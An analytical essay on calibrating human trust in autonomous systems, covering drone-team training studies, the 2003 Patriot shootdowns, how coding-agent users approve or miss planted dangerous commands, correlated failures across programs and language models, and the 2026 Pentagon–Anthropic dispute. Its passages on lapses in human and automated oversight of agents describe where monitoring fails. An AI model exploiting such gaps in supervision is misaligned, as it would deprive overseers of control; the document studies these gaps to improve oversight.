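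Changing the style of a machine's messages without adding information about its performance seems to do little. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 54 people worked with an AI teammate that used one of four communication styles, based on ability, benevolence and integrity. The styles generally made no significant difference to trust or to how well people's reliance matched the AI's performance, though the style that stressed benevolence was associated with lower trust late in the task. Teams did much better when their reliance matched the AI's performance, but some of this association may arise because the measure of that match included the AI's performance.

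### Training a team for a machine that fails

Trainers can prepare operators for failures before they happen. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tried this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* with 30 teams of three, who flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. In each team, one participant planned the route and another took the photographs. Both believed that a computer program was flying the drone, but a researcher was flying it from another room.

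All the teams learned the basic task from slides and a 40-minute training mission. Johnson and colleagues then varied the training in two ways:

- **Coordination training.** In the training mission, the pilot asked for or sent essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60, so that its human teammates would get into the habit of sharing information early.
- **Calibration training.** The slides warned participants that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. In the training mission it was slow to answer, and a researcher told participants to send their message again.

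A control group of ten teams had neither. Each team then flew five missions, and the last four contained failures. Some were equipment failures, such as screens going blank or one person losing the ability to send messages to the pilot. Others were failures of the pilot itself, which misunderstood messages, used the wrong speed and altitude, or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew to an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

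Teams that received calibration training agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" about as much after the last mission as after the first, and by then they trusted the pilot more than either of the other groups did. But they overcame no more failures than the control teams. The coordination-trained teams ended with less trust than the calibration-trained teams, yet they overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams and photographed targets more efficiently. Trust was therefore a poor guide to which programme improved performance.

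Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. The experiment supported neither prediction. The unexpected benefit of coordination training needs replication because each group had only ten teams. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity, so the effect on trust depended on how the researchers measured it.

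Calibrated trust could do little to help in this task, because only the pilot could steer the drone and participants had to keep working with it or give up on the target. Calibration matters most when the operator has other options, such as overriding a jet's heading or sending a different jet. The training also warned participants only in general terms that the pilot made mistakes, and did not teach them which situations caused those mistakes. It advised them to keep repeating messages, which suited a pilot that had misunderstood but not one that an enemy had hijacked. When the pilot was hijacked, the team had to report the deviation to someone else.

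More useful training would show operators particular failures and the conditions that produce them, as Search's proposed manual would. It could also give them reason to stop trusting the machine in some situations. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter instructor, argues in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that pilots must fly with real drones, just as they already fire real missiles in training. He wants drones to behave as consistently as a trained wingman, and he wants pilots to debrief them on why they acted as they did.

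Live flights can show pilots how a drone really moves, but a few successful flights are weak evidence that it rarely fails. If a drone has a dangerous fault on 1% of flights, a pilot who flies with it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may become more comfortable with it than those flights justify. In a simulator, instructors can introduce faults as often as they like. Lieutenant General Cropsey, quoted by Trevithick, also wants pilots to make their mistakes with CCAs in virtual exercises before they risk lives in the air. The best way to use those exercises to calibrate pilots' trust is to include failures and count how many the pilots catch.

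### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Training can also teach operators to trust a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew queried the aircraft's identification system, received no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on identifying false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software.

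The task force also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile tracks beside the nine real ones, and about 31% of its missile tracks would have been wrong. A system that classifies 99.99% of friendly aircraft correctly can therefore still raise unreliable alarms, and operators who know only its overall accuracy will overtrust them.

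If the missile had been real, a crew that waited might have died, so checking could be as dangerous as firing. It is therefore hard to treat the shootdown simply as operator error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces excessive reliance to users, technical design and organisations. All three contributed here. The crew had little practice with false alarms, the classification rules could confuse an aircraft with a missile, and the Army had chosen a largely automatic procedure.

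The Defense Science Board's task force recommended changing the software, displays and training, and giving operators more involvement and control. More control helps only if operators also have more time or better information. A crew member who sees the same false track as the software and has no other source of information is unlikely to catch the error by looking longer.

### What practice does to people who supervise software agents

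Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, now provide far more data on experienced supervisors than military systems do. Many of these agents ask permission before each action, and users can usually approve actions in advance or interrupt the agent while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions in advance in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

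Anthropic concludes that experienced users keep supervising the agent but change how they do it, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reliance rule recommends this behaviour if they step in at the right moments, but the frequency of interruptions doesn't show whether they do. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of interruptions. It found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed.

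The comparison may also involve different kinds of people, since those who reach 750 sessions kept using the agent and may have been readier to trust it from the start. Anthropic found stronger evidence of well-placed reliance among its own employees, though they are not typical users of its agent. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

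*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found a lower and steadier rate of interruption, at 3.5 to 5.2% of turns. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, whether they wrote much of the code or left it all to the agent. Yet when they left it to the agent, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects may have differed, so lax supervision may not explain the gap. Still, people can object to an agent's work just as often and let more vulnerabilities through.

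*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over much of that period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

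Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation: after many good experiences, reviewers approve code reflexively. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust better code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But reviewers who find fewer faults have fewer comments to write, and the reliance rule recommends less checking when a machine becomes more reliable. All the main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether their code improved, so the data fit both habituation and learned trust in better code.

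An experiment with a planted error can test whether people who refuse fewer requests are responding sensibly to a more reliable agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen at least 50 requests. The agent's reliability can't justify this fall, because the command was equally dangerous whenever it appeared.

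The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than developers do. Anthropic also published the result to support a feature it promotes, in which an automated check replaces most permission requests. Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests, which would be reasonable if nearly all of them were safe, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem to keep scrutinising decisions that require thought, but not a long series of routine requests.

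These checks are worth little under the reliance rule. Suppose an unnoticed dangerous command is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of a check. A check that caught every such command would be worthwhile unless the agent was safe more than 99.9% of the time. If the check catches only 5% of them, that threshold falls to 98%. In that case, a tired user who clicks through the requests loses little protection, because the checks were catching few dangerous commands. Asking that user for more approvals would add effort without making the agent much safer.

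Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same planted dangerous commands. Users still have a problem of trust, because they now rely on a check that missed the other 11%. Anthropic therefore recommends that people continue to review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Even careful supervisors tend to concentrate on one part of an agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some of its actions without looking closely. The danger may lie in the actions, because running a command can delete data and reading a file can expose passwords, and neither has to leave a trace in the finished code.

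The same survey suggests that practice and knowledge don't automatically produce specific trust. The freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, also approved actions without close review more often. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that knowing the risks makes people careful. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative of developers in general.

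### The limit set by attention

Every remedy so far takes attention, because an operator has to read a score, remember a lesson or watch an agent at work. Cropsey expects the load on pilots to grow once the Air Force connects all the CCAs' sensors. He wants a very complicated battle to seem simple to the pilot, and compares the right controls to a phone, which hides its complexity behind a screen anyone can use. The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one person will supervise. Proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

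A good confidence score can still help a pilot who has time for only a few checks by showing which decisions to check. Suppose four jets each make an equally important decision, and their chances of being right are 99%, 95%, 90% and 80%. The pilot can check only one, and a check always finds an error if there is one. Checking a jet at random catches 25% of the expected errors, while checking the least certain jet catches 56%. If the pilot has eight jets, two at each level, and still has time for only one check, the best choice catches 28%, half as much, even though the scores are just as good.

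For this purpose, the scores only need to rank the jets correctly. If every score were ten points too high, the scores would still direct the pilot to the right jet. But they would mislead a pilot deciding whether the least certain jet needed a check at all, and a commander deciding whether to send the jets.

A display that shows only the least certain jet would meet Cropsey's demand for simplicity by saving the pilot from reading four numbers. But if it often draws attention to decisions that turn out to be right, the pilot may learn to ignore it, as participants in Jackson and colleagues' experiment learned to discount an aid that gave false alarms. Showing the reasons behind each score would help the pilot judge the scores, but it would add to the reading.

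A system could also direct the pilot's attention without asking for a judgement about trust. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had pilots do other combat tasks while autonomous agents appeared to fly the aircraft through live manoeuvres. They tracked the pilots' eyes and heads and tested a system meant to balance attention between the autopilot and the other tasks. With the system, pilots did better on the tasks, trusted the autopilot more and reported less workload.

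Those gains are valuable, but they don't show whether reliance improved. A pilot can do better on other tasks by watching the autopilot less, which is a benefit only if the pilot still notices when it fails. The missing measurement is how many autopilot errors pilots caught in time, with and without the system.

Some methods for improving reliance take more time than a cockpit allows. Marusich and colleagues describe "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a machine's advice, for instance by having them make their own decision first. They cite an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which people missed fewer targets when the computer's marks appeared only after they had searched an image themselves. A radiologist might work this way, since the scan doesn't change in the meantime. A fighter pilot who had to identify each target unaided before seeing the jets' scores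 would lose much of the advantage of the jets.

Developers usually have more time, but many of those whom Wu and colleagues surveyed still found supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most said that agents had reduced their workload. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, developers wanted reliability, and more than half of the answers also called for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. Limits and an undo function reduce the harm from an uncaught error, so people can check less without having to judge the agent any better.

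A fighter pilot can't undo a missile launch or a collision, so firm limits matter more in the air. In Search's example, a pilot can send a jet only one command every five minutes. No display or training would let that pilot check what the jet does between commands, so the commander has to decide before take-off what it may do in that time.

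## Whether replaceable components reduce dependence on one provider

Before take-off, a commander can decide which company's mission program will fly a jet as well as what the jet may do. Under a standard such as A-GRA, the Air Force can load another program if the first performs badly or its supplier becomes uncooperative. That protects the Air Force only if the second program succeeds where the first one failed. Testers and operators also have to learn what the new program can do, and the switch has to happen in a reasonable time.

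### Programs that fail on the same cases

If two mission programs each get 5% of cases wrong and their failures are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases. If half of each program's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a deceptive radar signal, that cause makes both fail on 2.5% of cases. Coincidence adds a little under 0.1 percentage points, so both are wrong on about 2.6% of cases, ten times as many as when failures are independent. If an air force replaced the first program because of its failures, the second would also fail on about half of those cases.

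In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority's answer. The expected safety gain depended on the versions failing independently.

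Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 implied by their test statistic if the versions had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

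Using programmers from different universities gave little protection against shared failures. One version from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about two. Roughly half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson had already removed ambiguities from the specification, so they attributed such mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding.

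The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, most of the people who wrote them were inexperienced, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but said this did not make the method useless. Its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

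Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake in geometry, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

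Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend using several versions. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one poor program that caused more than half of the single-program failures. A careful customer would have rejected that program. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The others failed about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419, so voting removed failures that occurred in only one program but not those that programs shared.

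Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On its test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

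Those figures describe which wrong answer models choose, and other researchers have measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that the two always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Among the most capable models, errors correlated at 0.42 between providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one leading model and one openly available model correlated at only 0.07. A customer who replaces one leading provider's model with another's may therefore gain less diversity than one who adds a somewhat weaker, openly available model.

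*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined the use of several vendors as a hedge. Errors correlated at 0.43 across models from six companies, or 0.21 under a different scoring method. Because it used only 41 questions, the paper draws no conclusion about how much protection a mix of vendors gives.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every supplier fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, about twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

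Defenders of replaceable components can reply that customers can choose suppliers whose models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' answers together. They compared this measure with the models' errors on separate tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. The relationship between writing differences and shared failure is fairly weak, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance, but a buyer could use such a measure before signing a contract.

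A second program can still help when some failures are shared. Suppose a jet ran both programs from the example and alerted the pilot whenever their answers differed. If the programs gave the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures, the pilot would get an alert in about 6% of cases. If the pilot caught the error after every alert, 1.5% of cases would go wrong unnoticed, compared with 5% for a single unchecked program. The 1.5% is still ten times the 0.15% expected if the programs failed independently.

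These experiments tested short programs and language models, and the software that flies CCAs may behave differently. But rival mission programs on the same aircraft could still fail for the same reasons, because they read the same sensors and use the same interface, and suppliers may train them in similar simulated battles.

### A better program that the operator does not know

Replacing a program with a more accurate one can still harm an operator's judgement. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

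Bansal and colleagues had online workers sort objects on a simulated assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned four cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also sort an object themselves, always correctly, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was initially 80% accurate, so a worker who accepted every answer would break even on average. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares, and a worker who learned it could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object by accepting only the correct answers.

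Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better than before if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse than teams that had kept the old Marvin if it did. Accepting everything from the updated Marvin would have earned only one cent per object, so knowing where Marvin failed helped teams more than the five extra points of accuracy.

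Ordinary training does not prevent an updated model from making errors that the old version did not. Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple models on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40%, for predicting deaths in hospital, to 76%.

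Operators may not notice when a component has been replaced. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people tried to match historical portraits using search results from one of two facial recognition models, which the researchers switched at random. The newer model was far more accurate, but when asked after each task whether the model had changed, people were right 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse.

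These studies changed versions of a tool, but a program from a rival company could differ more than a new version does. If the aircraft flew the same way and the pilot directed it through the same cockpit controls, the pilot would see few signs of the switch. The service could announce the switch so that pilots know to be careful, but they would still have to learn where the new program fails.

A more ambitious reply is to train the replacement for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues penalize the new model during training when it gets a case wrong that the old one got right. They found that developers could often make the new model much more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though full compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to each user's cases, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average,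 though the improvement varied widely between users.

When the replacement comes from a rival supplier, this method requires the customer to own the old program's test results and have the right to share them. The version of the penalty also matters, because one that Bansal and colleagues tried trains the new model to imitate the old one's answers, which pushes it to copy the mistakes too. A replacement trained that way would feel familiar to the pilot but share its predecessor's failures, which would defeat much of the purpose of replacing it.

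### The price of testing every combination

As with the coastguard's agent, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a program fails less than 1% of the time. In general, after *n* such trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Suppose an air force has two mission programs, two types of aircraft and five tasks. That makes 20 combinations, and testing each to the 1% standard takes 6,000 trials in total, or 600 flights at ten trials per flight. A third program would add ten combinations and 3,000 trials. An update to an existing program would also require 3,000 trials if testers treat the updated version as new. If each of the two suppliers issued four updates a year, testers would need to run 24,000 trials a year.

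These calculations also assume that no trial fails. A program with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the standard allows, has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The chance that all 20 combinations do so at that failure rate is about one in 400. After one failure, a combination needs about 474 trials in total to meet the same standard.

A common interface reduces the work of connecting components, but the number of combinations to test still multiplies. Installing a program within hours, as Open Arsenal promises, would not shorten that testing.

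Defenders of replaceable components have two good replies. First, a single supplier also has to test its program on two aircraft and five tasks, which takes 3,000 trials, so having a spare program adds another 3,000. Second, evidence can carry over between aircraft. If the flight software really hides their differences, testers can try each program on each task on just one aircraft, for 3,000 trials in all.

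The claim that evidence from one aircraft carries over to another needs testing. Testers could give each program 300 trials per task on one aircraft and 60 on the other, for a total of 3,600. Sixty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate on the second aircraft is below about 5%. They would expose a program that reads headings wrongly, but might miss one that fails on 2% of turns when the aircraft is heavily loaded. Simulators make large numbers of trials practical, but if a simulator omits icing, none of its trials will test for it, whichever program and aircraft are combined.

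Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical tests cannot show that software is reliable enough when lives depend on it, even with several versions. For example, if two programs each complete 60 trials without failure, each has shown a failure rate below about 5%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail together on less than 0.25% of cases, but only if their failures are independent. Showing that joint rate directly takes 1,200 trials without a joint failure.

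### The parties that everyone still relies on

An air force that buys mission software from several suppliers still has a single owner of the interface. It may also have a single integrator, who connects the components, and a single certifier, who decides whether they are safe to fly together. A mistake by any of these affects every supplier's software.

Suppose an aircraft has two independent programs, each of which fails on 5% of cases, and needs only one of them to work. Both fail on 0.25% of cases. If a fault in the interface also defeats both programs on 1% of cases, the total failure rate is about 1.25%, and four fifths of the failures come from the interface. Adding an equally reliable, independent program from a third supplier would cut the total only to about 1.01%.

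The interceptor experiments contain a small example of an interface owner's mistake. Ron and colleagues found that the specification did not make clear how to compare certain angles. Some programs compared the angle itself and others its complement. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but not in the rounded arithmetic that the specification required. Their reference program used one method, so programs that used the other counted as wrong, but a different reading of the specification would have reversed which programs counted as wrong.

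The reference program also shows how much depends on the certifier. Knight and Leveson judged every version against a single "gold" program, which had passed several million tests. They acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to the gold program and all the others, though they considered this very unlikely. If a government's test scenarios leave out a kind of jamming, every supplier could pass them and none might be ready for it. In that case the pull-down effect would be justified.

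Defenders can reply that it is better to concentrate trust in the customer than to leave it with a supplier, because the US government has no commercial reason to favour one program and an interface that many companies use gives many engineers a chance to find its faults. This argument is strongest for the service that owns the standard. Allies and contractors who adopt the standard depend on that government's decisions instead of a supplier's, and pilots still cannot inspect the interface or the certifier's tests.

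### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to replace an uncooperative supplier, Anthropic, whose language model, Claude, the military had been using in its classified systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, reports that Anthropic's contracts prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department (formerly the Department of Defense) to require that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

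On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The government more often applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

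Even a replaceable component can take months to remove. The department kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In June, three months after the order, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow, but he did not say that it had stopped using Claude altogether.

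The legal position was still unsettled in late November. The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters, says that Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In an interview two days later, Michael confirmed that the department still regarded the company as a risk.

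The episode gives the modular view some support. Because rival suppliers existed, the department could reject Anthropic's terms without giving up language models. By November, eight and a half months after the order, it said it had stopped using Claude for the disputed purposes.

Nobody outside the department can tell whether the switch from Claude met the conditions for a successful replacement. The available accounts don't give its cost, compare Claude with the models that took over its work, or show whether the department met the September deadline everywhere. Language models are also easier to exchange than the software that flies a jet, because they take in and produce mostly text. If measurements of other language models are a guide, rivals of similar ability may share many of Claude's errors.

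Replacing Anthropic with another provider changes which company can influence the model but does not remove that influence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its model after deployment. The court's majority still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train and update their models, so the same reasoning applies to them.

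Switching also affected other companies. The law firm warns that contractors who build on Anthropic's models now face possible breaches of contract and disruption to their work. These contractors had no dispute with Anthropic, and a replacement that suited the department might not suit them. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that figure.

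The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a fault. Michael complained that a supplier that prohibits weapons development is useless to a department whose suppliers make weapons, while Anthropic considered the same prohibitions safeguards. If a customer can replace any component whose limits it dislikes, a supplier that insists on limits can delay some uses but probably can't prevent them. An operator who had relied on Claude's restrictions would have to find out what the replacement model refuses to do, because its accuracy on other tasks would not show that.
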